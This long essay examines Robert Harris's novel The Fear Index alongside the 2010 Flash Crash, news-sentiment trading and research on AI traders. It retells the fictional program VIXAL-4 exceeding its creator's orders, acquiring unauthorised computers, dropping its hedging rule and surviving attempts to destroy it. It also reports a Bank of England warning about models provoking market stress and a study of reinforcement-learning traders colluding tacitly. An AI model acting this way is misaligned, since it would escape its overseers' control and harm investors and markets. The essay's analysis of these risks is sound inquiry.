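# Robert Harris on AI, algorithms and technology, from The Fear Index to 2026

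## The novel, the 2010 Flash Crash and how computers trade

Robert Harris (born 1957) is a British novelist and former political journalist who writes mostly about power and the people who hold it. His first novel, *Fatherland* (1992), is a detective story set in 1964 in a world where Hitler won the war. *Conclave* (2016) follows the election of a pope, and *The Second Sleep* (2019) describes a medieval society that arose after the modern one collapsed. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Harris, Robert* classes *The Fear Index* (2011), his novel about artificial intelligence, as a technothriller. Sky broadcast a four-part television version in 2022.

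When the novel came out, Harris told interviewers that people might end up subservient to intelligent machines, and that the financial markets already showed how. He built his plot around the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

### Funds, quants and fast traders

A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy or institutional clients. It can bet on prices falling as well as rising, and it usually bets on a fall by short selling. The fund borrows a share, sells it for $100, buys it back later for $80, returns it to the lender and keeps the $20 difference. If the price rises instead, the fund loses money, and the potential loss has no limit.

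Some hedge funds leave these decisions largely to quants, who are mathematicians, physicists and programmers who design trading strategies from data. In the Spectator article *Investment special*, Davis (2011) named Renaissance Technologies, Winton Capital and Man Group as firms that employed scores of scientists and few economists. Winton made a £288 million profit in 2008, when most investors lost heavily.

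In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides or carries out trades by following set or learned rules. High-frequency trading is the extreme case, in which the trader holds a position for seconds or less and profits from tiny price differences. By 2011, high-speed traders accounted for a third of daily share trading in London and as much as three quarters in the United States, according to figures from the British government's chief scientist that Davis reported.

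The Fear Index takes its title from the nickname of the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing. The Chicago Board Options Exchange calculates it from the prices of options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. Investors pay more for options when they expect large moves, so the VIX rises when they are nervous.

### The plot of *The Fear Index*

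Alex Hoffmann is an American physicist who had a breakdown at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and left to found a hedge fund in the city. The fund manages $10 billion and trades using VIXAL-4, a machine-learning program that searches the world's news and online chatter for signs of fear and bets on what frightened investors will do next. Real firms sell simpler software, called news analytics, that turns news and social media text into trading signals. In *Robert Harris*, a feature for the Independent, Tonkin (2011) quotes the novel's reasoning that human beings "always behave in such predictable ways when they're frightened".

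The novel takes place over roughly 24 hours. Hoffmann receives a first edition of Darwin's book on the emotions from a sender he cannot identify. An intruder attacks him at home, and he discovers that somebody has used his name to have cameras installed in his house and office. At the fund, VIXAL-4 takes on more risk than the staff think sane. The chief risk officer protests, and Hoffmann's business partner, Hugo Quarry, fires him. The police find the risk officer's body the same day.

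Hoffmann realises that the program has been acting in his name and beyond his orders, and that it has a warehouse full of computers he never authorised. As the markets crash, he burns the warehouse down and almost dies in the fire. But Quarry learns that VIXAL-4 is still trading and has made an enormous profit from the crash. He decides to let it carry on, and the program declares itself alive.

Reviewers compared the book with *Frankenstein*, and Michiko Kakutani of the New York Times, quoted in The Week, was also reminded of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the novel, the trading program appears to cause the crash. According to a note near the end, the crash itself really happened.

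### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The official account is the final version of the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released on 30 September 2010. Most of the figures below come from its text. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces long passages of it. All times are New York time.

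The crash began in Chicago, in the market for a futures contract called the E-mini. The contract is based on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and lets an investor bet on the whole share market, or insure against a fall, in a single trade. One contract was then worth a little over $50,000.

By that afternoon, worry about Greek government debt had already pulled the Dow Jones Industrial Average down by more than 300 points, and buyers were growing scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect a holding of shares. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale would take. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year.

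High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts, and so did some longer-term investors. Arbitrageurs, who buy something where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is expensive, also bought E-minis. At the same time, they sold the underlying shares, or a fund that tracks them, which spread the selling from the futures market to the share market.

High-frequency firms do not keep what they buy, so within minutes they were selling too, in competition with the program. Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44, the E-mini lost about 3%. With few outside buyers left, the firms began to trade with one another, which the regulators' staffs compared to a game of hot potato. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

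By 2:45:28 the outstanding orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds. It takes effect when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise drive the price too far, which for the E-mini meant six index points. During the pause traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trade goes through, and an auction then sets the price at which the market reopens. Buyers came back, and the price steadied at 2:45:33 and began to climb. By 3:08 the E-mini had recovered nearly all of its loss.

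The prices of individual shares moved even more sharply. Many automated firms had paused or withdrawn when their systems detected the extreme moves, so ordinary investors who were selling found almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only quotes left were placeholders that dealers had posted without expecting anyone to trade on them. Procter & Gamble fell by 37% before it recovered. At its lowest, the Dow was down 998.5 points, or about 9%. It had lost some 600 of those points in five minutes, and it regained most of them in the next twenty.

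### Why the selling sped up

A rule that limits a seller to 9% of trading volume is cautious as long as heavy volume means that many people want to buy. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If volume triples to 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even if the number of investors who want to own the contracts has not grown.

The real numbers were close to these. Kirilenko and colleagues counted an average of 98.67 E-minis traded per second, or about 5,900 a minute, on the three days before the crash. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished the order in about two hours and twenty minutes. On 6 May it sold 35,000 in roughly thirteen minutes, or about 2,700 a minute, five times as fast.

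The program's own sales also count as volume, but by themselves they do little harm. A sale of 100 contracts adds 9 to the next minute's selling, those 9 add less than one, and the effect dies away. But if fast traders pass each contract around so that it changes hands twelve times before reaching someone who will hold it, 100 contracts produce 1,200 of volume, and the program sells 108 in the next minute and 117 in the one after. Selling grows in this way once each contract changes hands more than about eleven times (1 divided by 0.09). This is a toy model, not a measurement of what happened, but it shows how two individually harmless rules can do harm in combination.

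This kind of loop also doesn't need fast computers. In October 1987 the Dow fell by more than 22% in a day, and Davis blames much of the fall on portfolio insurance, a technique of selling index futures as prices fell to limit investors' losses. The sales pushed prices down, and the lower prices triggered more sales.

Analysts have disagreed about how aggressively the mutual fund's program sold. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the program never submitted an order that would execute immediately against a waiting buyer. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do execute that way. Their evidence is more direct and fits the official account.

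### What later work found

Andrei Kirilenko and his three co-authors, all of whom had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors, had a record of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. They picked out the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding very little, and labelled the sixteen busiest "High Frequency Traders". These sixteen did about a third of all trading on the three days before the crash. The economists estimated, second by second, how the group's holdings moved with the price on those days, then tested whether the relationship changed on 6 May, the day of the crash. It hardly changed while prices were falling, but the slower intermediaries, a group of about 190 accounts, did change their behaviour.

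The fast traders' holdings were small compared with the selling. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower intermediaries never more than 1,500, while longer-term sellers outsold longer-term buyers by almost 34,000 during the fall. That does not make the fast traders blameless, since shortly before the five-second pause they sold about 2,000 contracts while the price was dropping steeply. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from their regressions, because prices and holdings affect each other. Their study is also less independent of the official account than it looks, because the regulators' staffs relied in part on an early version of it.

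A different suspect appeared in April 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his bedroom in his parents' house in west London. Fortune (2015) noted that US regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played any part in the crash. The charge was spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to the CFTC (2015), Sarao had modified an ordinary trading platform to place four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices and keep them at least three or four steps above the lowest price on offer. Because the orders moved with the market, other traders could see them but almost nobody could buy from them.

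Sarao later admitted to running this program for more than four hours on 6 May 2010. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program modified its orders over 81,000 times that day, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the market. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, helped prosecutors with other cases, and in January 2020 received a year of home detention, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

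The CFTC held only that Sarao's orders contributed to an imbalance between sellers and buyers, that the imbalance helped to dry up the market, and that this, together with other events, led to the crash. A legal commentary, FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, rejects even that, arguing that Sarao's conduct on the day was habitual. The CFTC itself alleged that he had used the program on more than 400 trading days, and the market did not collapse on the others. This is a good argument against treating Sarao as the sole cause, but it has less force against the milder claim that he weakened a market in which someone else was about to sell $4.1 billion of futures.

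### Whether anyone had lost control

In September 2011 Tonkin told readers of the Independent that high-frequency trading had run riot on 6 May, "cutting loose from all human control". He cited a finding that the trading algorithms were "clearly a contributing factor", which he credited to the SEC. Davis attributes the same words to the International Organisation of Securities Commissions, a body of national regulators. Whoever made it, the finding does not show that the algorithms escaped human control. A working group of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, denied that high-frequency trading was the main trigger, though it warned that such trading could speed up and spread shocks that began elsewhere. When the official findings came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) summed them up in a statement, *Crash Cart*, with the words "there was no one culprit".

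Those findings do not support Tonkin's view. Strictly, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system they built. On 6 May a person chose the 9% rule and set no price limit. The high-frequency programs traded as they did every day, and Sarao's program did what he wanted. An exchange stopped the fall in five seconds with a device it had installed for that purpose. Unlike VIXAL-4 in the novel, no program in the official account formed its own plans.

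Tonkin's point about speed was better supported. Academics working for the British government found no direct evidence that computer trading had made prices more volatile, but they thought it might make crises "more likely to occur in the first place". The market for US government debt had a similar jolt in October 2014. No human trader could have followed 27,000 contracts changing hands in fourteen seconds, let alone intervened, and the safeguard that worked was also automatic. Any control people had at 2:45 that afternoon came from rules they had written beforehand, one of which was bad.

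## Harris's research into hedge funds and what he learned

Harris had been considering the idea for about a decade before the Flash Crash. He told Glor in *"The Fear Index," by Robert Harris*, a CBS News interview, that he wanted to write a *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for the present century. The threat to freedom would come from a private company with new technology, rather than from a state that watches everybody, as in George Orwell's novel. He kept thinking about this while he wrote other books, and settled on finance only after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008.

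Harris took the surveillance in *The Fear Index* from Orwell. His other model was Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which gave him the inventor who loses control of his creation. The epigraph to the first chapter is a passage from *Frankenstein* on the dangers of acquiring knowledge.

Harris told Glor that he had just started writing the book when the crash of 6 May 2010 happened, and that it "could have come straight out of my novel". So he already had the company, the technology and the financial setting, and the crash gave him a real day on which to set the story. He signed the acknowledgements fourteen months later, in July 2011. The write-up of his February 2012 interview with NPR, the American public radio network, which survives as HPPR's *Robert Harris, In 'Fear' Of A Financial Frankenstein*, instead calls the crash the catalyst for the book.

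### The people he consulted

Harris relied on people in the business for the finance in *The Fear Index*. The first person he thanks in the book is Neville Quie of the bank Citi, who made introductions and, with Cameron Small, guided him through "the labyrinth of shorts and out-of-the-money puts". A put is an option to sell at a fixed price, and it is out of the money when that price is below the current one. If a share trades at $100, the right to sell it at $80 might cost $1. That option usually expires worthless, but if the share falls to $60 it is worth $20. A trader who expects panic can buy many of these puts cheaply.

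Charles Scott, formerly of Morgan Stanley, discussed the concept with Harris and read the manuscript. He also introduced Harris to Andre Stern of Oxford Asset Management, David Keetly and John Mansell of the Polar Capital Alva Fund, and Eli Lederman, who had run the share-trading platform Turquoise. Christian Holzer advised Harris on the VIX, and Philippe Jabre of Jabre Capital Partners advised him on the markets in general.

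Harris spent a day at BlueCrest, a large hedge fund company, watching its algorithmic team at work. This was probably the closest he came to seeing a real version of Hoffmann's firm. He thanks Leda Braga, Mike Platt and Pawel Lewicki of BlueCrest. Platt had co-founded the company, and Braga, an engineer by training, ran its computer-driven fund, BlueTrend. That fund followed trends in prices, a much more ordinary strategy than searching the world's news for signs of fear, as Hoffmann's firm does.

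Ian Bird, who headed the computing grid for the Large Hadron Collider, gave Harris two tours of CERN and told him what the laboratory had been like in the 1990s. The physicist Bryan Lynn, who had worked at both CERN and Merrill Lynch, described moving between the two, which is roughly the move Hoffmann makes. Harris also consulted a Geneva police officer about procedure and three radiologists about brain scans. He borrowed the artist Angela Palmer's work for Hoffmann's wife to exhibit in the novel. He jokingly thanks the film director Paul Greengrass for sharing "numerous Liquidity Replenishment Points", which was the New York Stock Exchange's term for pauses in automatic trading after sharp price moves.

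Harris's research was serious, which explains why the trading scenes are convincing, but it was lopsided. He thanks no regulator, and nobody specifically for advice on artificial intelligence. In a review for the newspaper The National, Luke Kennard imagined that the fund managers had been only too happy to keep the premise technically plausible. They could tell Harris how a fund makes money when prices fall, but their expertise didn't extend to whether a program could come to pursue its own aims. Harris absolves all his advisers of the book's "errors of fact, misguided opinions and Gothic flights of fantasy".

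### The quants and the crisis

In early 2013 The Independent's *Faith in computer-driven funds shaken as top trader suffers loss* reported that some people in the City of London thought Hoffmann was based on David Harding, the founder of Winton. Like Hoffmann, Harding built a business on trading software, and Winton's $10 billion futures fund was the same size as Hoffmann's. But the article's phrase "said by some" is weak evidence, and Harris does not thank Harding in the book. Tina Brown's video interview with Harris for The Daily Beast also covered who Hoffmann was based on, and whether quants feel guilt.

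The novel portrays the quants unflatteringly. Hoffmann pays new researchers $250,000 a year before bonuses and fines them for bringing paper or pens to work. They no longer make trades themselves, and Kennard quotes the narrator comparing them to a "lazy driver" who cannot get around town without satellite navigation.

Hoffmann also tells investors that markets have become more volatile because the internet spreads information so widely that it exaggerates people's mood swings. He is a character selling a fund, so this is not necessarily Harris's own analysis. The theory also looks weaker now, because the VIX closed at a record low of 9.14 in November 2017, when far more people were using social media than in 2010.

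In his own comments in the autumn of 2011, Harris talked more about politics than about quants. Burke (2011), in *We Have Nothing To Fear But The Fear Index Itself*, reproduces part of an interview for the Irish Examiner in which Harris called the financial crisis "a much, much bigger story than 9/11". He thought people underestimated it because it had no burning towers. He fairly paraphrased Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, as saying that it was possibly the worst financial crisis ever. King had called it the most serious at least since the 1930s, "if not ever".

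Harris told Burke that he had always seen himself as a political writer, and that the crisis was "where politics is right now". A few months later he told NPR that anyone who wanted to write about power should look at computers and financial markets, because they were closer than political parties to what guides people's lives. Finance was therefore less of a departure for him than it looked. He had come to *Fatherland* in a similar way, by studying Hitler's plans for the post-war world and inventing a story inside them.

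### What Harris found to be "quite common"

"I thought I was making it up," Harris told NPR about the idea of trading on fear-related words. After he finished the novel, he "discovered this is happening [and] quite common, actually". He said that topics trending on Facebook and Twitter are "read by algorithms and factored into calculations as to what shares to buy". He also told Glor that computers were making investment decisions based on social media trends, which he had thought was "complete fantasy".

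A third version appears in Commonweal, where the reviewer Edward Wheeler says Harris confessed in "a PBS interview" that his premise was old news. Wheeler may be referring to PBS NewsHour's *Fictional Thriller Tackles Dangers of High-Frequency Trading* (2012), broadcast on 15 March, in which the economics correspondent Paul Solman interviewed Harris. Wheeler could also have confused PBS, the American public television broadcaster, with NPR, a separate organisation.

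The versions also differ on what the real programs monitor. In Wheeler's paraphrase, they scan company reports and the financial press for signs of worry or panic, while in the words that NPR and CBS printed, they follow trends on social media. The two practices had different histories, and Harris's "quite common" is much more accurate for scanning reports and news than for following social media.

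### How a program turns news into a trade

News analytics software does its work in a few steps. It takes in a story, identifies the companies that the story mentions, and scores the text. One score is for sentiment, or how good or bad the news is. Another is for relevance, since a company may be the subject of a story or merely appear in its last paragraph. A third is for novelty, because a report that repeats this morning's news should not count twice. A simple trading rule might multiply the three. Suppose that a regulator opens an investigation into an imaginary company, Acme, and the software picks up three stories:

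| Story | Sentiment | Relevance | Novelty | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator investigates Acme's accounts | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.80 |
| Second website repeats the report | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.08 |
| Gloomy article on the industry mentions Acme | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.10 |

If the rule is to sell short whenever the signal falls below −0.5, only the first story triggers a trade. Say the program sells 16,000 borrowed shares at $50 and buys them back at $49 once other investors have read the news. It makes $16,000, less perhaps $3,200 in trading costs. But if faster programs push the price down to $49.10 before its order arrives, it makes only $1,600 before costs, so it can lose money even if it reads the story perfectly.

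VIXAL-4 instead trades on the mood of the whole market. Fear words might normally make up 200 of every 100,000 words a program reads, with the daily count typically varying by about 20. If the count reached 260 one day, three times the usual variation above normal, the program could buy puts on a share index and wait for it to fall.

### How common it was, and whether it worked

Economists had tried something like this well before Harris wrote. In *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (2007), Paul Tetlock measured the pessimism of a daily Wall Street Journal column from 1984 to 1999 by counting types of words. Share prices tended to fall the day after an unusually gloomy column and then recover. The effect was real but tiny, with a typical rise in pessimism followed by a fall of about 0.08% in the Dow, or eight cents on a $100 share. Trading costs would use up much of any profit from betting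 on it.

By 2011, companies including Thomson Reuters and RavenPack were selling the necessary data. Gautam Mitra and three colleagues reviewed the technology in *Automated analysis of news to compute market sentiment* (2011), commissioned by Foresight, the British government's project on computer trading. The review covered the software and its effects on trading and liquidity, meaning how easily people can buy or sell without moving the price. The technology already existed, so Harris was right that he had not invented it.

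It is less clear that the practice was common. Graham Bowley's New York Times article *Computers That Trade on the News* (December 2010) cited an estimate by the consultancy Aite Group that about 35% of quantitative trading firms were exploring whether to use data of this kind. Two years earlier, about 2% had used it. Exploring the data is well short of trading on it, but interest was clearly growing.

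Trading based on social media posts was newer, and much of the excitement about it came from a single paper. In *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, which appeared online in October 2010, Johan Bollen, Huina Mao and Xiaojun Zeng analysed almost ten million tweets from 2008. They expanded the vocabulary of a standard psychological questionnaire about mood to 964 terms, and used these to score each day's tweets on six moods, such as calm and happiness. Then they trained a neural network to predict the Dow from its values over the previous three days, with and without the mood scores.

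With calm included, the network correctly predicted whether the Dow would rise or fall 86.7% of the time (the version of the paper first posted online gave 87.6%). The test covered only fifteen trading days in December 2008, and the network was right on thirteen of them. Without any information from Twitter it was right on eleven, so the evidence that mood helps is a difference of two days. Bollen and colleagues also tried several combinations of moods, most of which did no better than past prices alone, and the more combinations researchers try, the more likely one is to do well by luck.

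In *Shy of the Character Limit* (2017), Michael Lachanski and Steven Pav tried to repeat the work of Bollen and colleagues. They built several mood measures from tweets but could not reproduce the original pattern of results. They did find a mood effect in the months that Bollen and colleagues had studied, but it vanished when they added earlier data, as one would expect if the first result had been a coincidence of the period.

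A London firm, Derwent Capital Markets, started a hedge fund based on Twitter sentiment in 2011, before the replication. The fund traded for about a month, reported a gain of 1.86%, and closed. Funds were experimenting with social media when Harris spoke to NPR, but he exaggerated somewhat in calling the practice "quite common", and nobody had shown that the method worked for long.

Language models have since made the reading far better, because they can take in a whole sentence, while the older programs mostly counted words. In the 2025 revision of *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang gave news headlines to GPT-4, a model from 2023 that is now well behind the best, and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's shares. They used headlines from after its training data ended, so that the data could not include what happened next. A portfolio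 that bought on the good news and sold short on the bad would have gained on about 90% of days, but only at prices from before the news came out, which no trader could have had. GPT-4's answers also helped predict the slower price movements that followed, especially for small companies and after bad news. A fund could trade on these slower movements, but the returns from doing so shrank as more investors adopted language models.

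In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues tested trading strategies built on language models, using two decades of data and more than 100 shares. Most of the advantage that earlier studies had found over shorter periods and with fewer shares disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when the market was rising and lost heavily when it fell, which is when VIXAL-4 makes its fortune.

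## His warning that people could end up serving machines

Harris explained his fear of machines in his February 2012 NPR interview. The write-up's boldest statement, that people could end up subservient to computers with artificial intelligence, is NPR's summary of his anxiety. His own words, as HPPR preserves them, are more hedged.

Harris had a sense that "human beings have started to work for the machine", although trading machines supposedly work for people by making markets more efficient. NPR, paraphrasing *The Fear Index*, describes power passing from politicians and financiers to millions of linked computers. Harris said this network was "not alive in any recognizable sense", yet was "determining our existence" and was "slightly outside human control". He said no world leader had a grip on the financial markets, which had become "too big, too fast". Of where this was heading, he said,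 "I don't think we will see it coming until it's too late."

The point about world leaders is weaker than it seems, because governments lost to markets long before computers did most of the trading. In September 1992, with very little help from algorithms, currency traders forced Britain out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which tied the pound to other currencies.

Harris was more convincing about people working for the machine, at least as a description of a fund like Hoffmann's. *The politics of algorithmic finance*, a review essay in the journal Contexto Internacional, compares the novel's trading floor with the one in Tom Wolfe's *The Bonfire of the Vanities* (1987), where young men in shirtsleeves sweat and shout. At Hoffmann's firm, four dozen quants stare at screens, and none of them talks above a whisper. They maintain the program that does the trading. Hoffmann tells investors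 that computers are replacing educated people such as translators, legal clerks and accountants, and the firm's slogan describes a future company with no workers or managers. Still, people paid to look after a machine are its servants only if they can't switch it off.

### Losing control, and machines with aims

Harris conflates two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a system nobody intended as a whole, and nobody fully understands, can escape control. The second is that a machine may pursue its own aims. He blurred them when he told NPR that a plunging Dow makes people feel "in the grip of some alien force", since a force can be out of control without having aims.

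Events can escape control without much intelligence being involved. In a bank run, each depositor acts sensibly by withdrawing money, but together they ruin a bank that most of them would have preferred to keep open. Similarly, the programs in the Flash Crash each ran as instructed but interacted badly. Harris's market evidence therefore supports the claim about control, in the mild form his word "slightly" suggests, but not the claim about aims.

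Pauses, price limits and slower trading help when harmless rules combine badly, but they would be much less useful against a program that could plan its way around them, like the one in Harris's novel.

### Frankenstein in Geneva

Mary Shelley began *Frankenstein* in 1816 beside Lake Geneva, where Lord Byron had rented the Villa Diodati. Harris took his epigraph from her book and set *The Fear Index* on the same shore, and Tonkin noticed that the names of characters and places allude to Shelley's circle. In both books, a gifted man makes something in private, learns too late what it is doing, and ruins himself trying to destroy it. In the warehouse full of computers, one of the fund's partners feels like a parent seeing a child "unselfconsciously at large in the world".

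Tonkin also points out that the mathematician Ada Lovelace was Byron's daughter. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, Lovelace wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. VIXAL-4 breaks this rule in part, because it originates methods that Hoffmann never thought of, but it is much less clear that it originates a purpose.

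The parallel with Shelley fails here. Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature on the night it comes to life. The creature starts out gentle, but people drive it away, and it kills out of loneliness and resentment. VIXAL-4 has no such grievance, because Hoffmann was loyal to it. Jonathan Nitzan and Shimshon Bichler recount in *The capitalist algorithm* (2014) that CERN fired him for refusing to restrain an early version that was creeping into the laboratory's computers. The novel gives the program no purpose except "survival through the accumulation of money". The pursuit of money is enough to explain the survival, since a program can't earn anything once someone has switched it off.

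The political economists Nitzan and Bichler explain how that purpose leads to a crash. The fund exists to beat the average, and it can do so either by earning more or by making everyone else earn less. If the market rises 6% in a year and the fund gains 10%, the fund beats the market by 4 percentage points. If it could instead bet on a fall and then cause one, so that the market dropped 9% while the bets gained 15%, it would win by 24 points. Hoffmann had programmed VIXAL-4 to hedge, which means balancing its bets so that a wrong guess about the market would not ruin the fund. The program drops this rule because it gets in the way of beating the average.

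An earlier scene makes the same point on a smaller scale. During a demonstration for investors, VIXAL-4 bets heavily against Vista Airways, an apparently healthy company, and then the television news shows one of the airline's planes crashing in Moscow. Much later the reader learns that the program had picked up a warning on a jihadist website while the plane was still in the air. A person who found that warning might have called the police, but VIXAL-4 traded on it because Hoffmann had built it to trade.

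King Midas, who is already in the book, is a better myth for all this. Tonkin quotes its description of Hoffmann as having "created King Midas out of silicon chips". Midas suffered because he got exactly what he had asked for, a touch that turned everything to gold, including his food.

### The critics' case

Nitzan and Bichler think Harris should have blamed capitalism rather than the computer program. In their theory, capitalism is a system of power in which owners compete to increase their wealth faster than the average, and this competition made people behave like parts of a machine long before anyone programmed a computer to trade. They borrow the comparison from Lewis Mumford, who described the organised societies that built the monuments of the ancient Near East as a "megamachine". In this account, Hoffmann is a puppet, and VIXAL-4's intelligence is "anything but autonomous" because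 it follows the same logic as every other investor. The novel supports their view where it compares passing moral judgement on the program to judging a shark, and adds that the program was "simply behaving like a hedge fund".

This explains something Harris left out of his interview. Quarry chooses to leave VIXAL-4 running for the money. If people have begun to work for the machine, the pay is a large part of the reason. But Nitzan and Bichler's conclusion about autonomy goes too far. A program can serve the logic of capital even when no capitalist can control it, and in their own retelling VIXAL-4 has spread to so many computers that there is "really no way to stop it".

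In the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *The Fear Index and Frankenstein Finance*, Paul Langley, who writes about the politics of finance, agrees that today's markets are monstrous but finds it disempowering to think about them through Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. He argues that if readers see finance as a monster on the loose, they can only despair, as Hoffmann does. He prefers research on the technical and physical side of trading because it shows how fragile the system is, and so how open to political change. The Flash Crash partly supports his view, since people at an exchange had chosen the rule that stopped the fall and could have chosen others. His objection to Harris is limited, though, because a discouraging warning can still be correct.

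*The politics of algorithmic finance* says more bluntly that the trading algorithms of its day were "not sophisticated enough to threaten the global economy". It makes this claim in passing, without arguing for it, but one of its examples gives it some support. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of two explosions at the White House. Trading programs apparently picked up the message and sold, and the Dow fell 143.5 points. Algorithms were also responsible for the recovery, which took less than five minutes.

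The episode is good evidence that markets can absorb a shock from simple programs. But the mutual fund's program of 6 May 2010, which had one short rule about volume, suggests that a program can be dangerous without being sophisticated.

### Programs that find their own strategies

Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at Bristol, expected the simplicity to be temporary. In a 2011 paper for the British government's Foresight project, he predicted that robot traders designed by computers could replace those designed by people, who were "too bandwidth-limited, and too slow" to compete. Tonkin, who thought the paper read uncannily like a commentary on the novel, also quotes Cliff's warning that the new programs' performance might be "extremely difficult to understand or explain".

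Cliff's claim about explaining AI has held up better than his claim about it replacing people. In a 2024 survey cited in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), about half of the British financial firms that responded had only a partial understanding of the AI they used. About 55% of the uses they reported involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Trading firms and hedge funds had begun to use neural networks, mostly inside rule-based systems with a person in the loop. A program that trades alone has to decide when to buy, how much to buy and how much risk to take, and many markets don't provide enough good data to train it to do all that. Neural networks can also behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those in their training data, such as a crash.

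The same report describes a risk that closely resembles the plot of Harris's 2011 thriller. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that if advanced models come to trade with more autonomy, they "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely. The committee was describing a possibility and gave no example of a model that had done this.

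### Two programs that learned not to compete

Economists have tested a milder version of the danger in simulated markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a market with two traders who know what an asset is really worth. The more either trader buys, the higher the price rises for both.

Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and every 1,000 shares the two traders buy raise the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares in the model. The price rises by $8, so each makes $4 a share, or $16,000. If they formed a cartel, each would buy only 3,000 shares, the price would rise by $6, and each would make $18,000. But each trader would then have an incentive to cheat. A trader who secretly buys 4,500 shares while the other sticks to 3,000 makes $20,250, and the other's profit drops to $13,500.

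Human traders usually have to talk to each other to hold such a deal together. Dou and colleagues replaced them with programs that could not communicate and that learned by reinforcement, which means trying actions and repeating the ones that pay. Each program kept a table with a score for every combination of market situation and order size. After each trade it corrected the relevant score:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best score available in the next situation)

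The programs' only inputs were the previous price and the asset's previous and current values. At first they chose among fifteen order sizes at random, and over time they relied more on their scores. The economists ran 1,000 sessions and continued each until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds in a row.

They measured the result on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). When other investors' random trading was light, the programs averaged about 0.75, with profits about 10% above the competitive level. In the example above, that would be roughly $17,500 each.

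Dou and colleagues tested what sustained the arrangement by disturbing the price with an unexpected order. The programs did not react to a tiny disturbance. After a larger one, both traded aggressively for about two rounds, which cut their own profits, and then held back again. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. A suspicious price sets off a short price war, and the prospect of that war makes cheating unprofitable. When Dou and colleagues stopped showing the programs the previous price, the average fell from 0.75 to zero.

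The programs also ended up colluding when random trading was heavy, through what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". If a large order does badly by chance, the program gives it a low score and stops placing orders of that size, so the score is never corrected. If the order does well by chance, the program repeats it until the inflated score falls to its true level. Luck affects the results of large orders most, so the programs learn to avoid them and place the small orders a cartel would have chosen. These programs are far cruder than the AI systems of 2026, but they still made the simulated market less liquid and its prices less informative.

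Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counted 322 variants of the word "collusion" in the Wharton paper and asked how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. The complaint about the word is fair, but the missing agreement is the interesting part for Harris's argument, because a regulator could read every message the traders' owners had sent and find nothing wrong.

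A more serious doubt is whether the laboratory results apply to real markets. Both programs used the same learning method with the same settings, in a market whose rules never changed, and the experiments took at least 20 million rounds to settle. At one round per second, that is more than three years of US trading days. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, argues that such results should carry over because algorithms cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. But the two differ whether or not algorithms can detect it, since real rivals keep changing their programs. Goldstein also makes a more modest forecast than Cliff, expecting people to go on trading because they have sources of information that algorithms lack.

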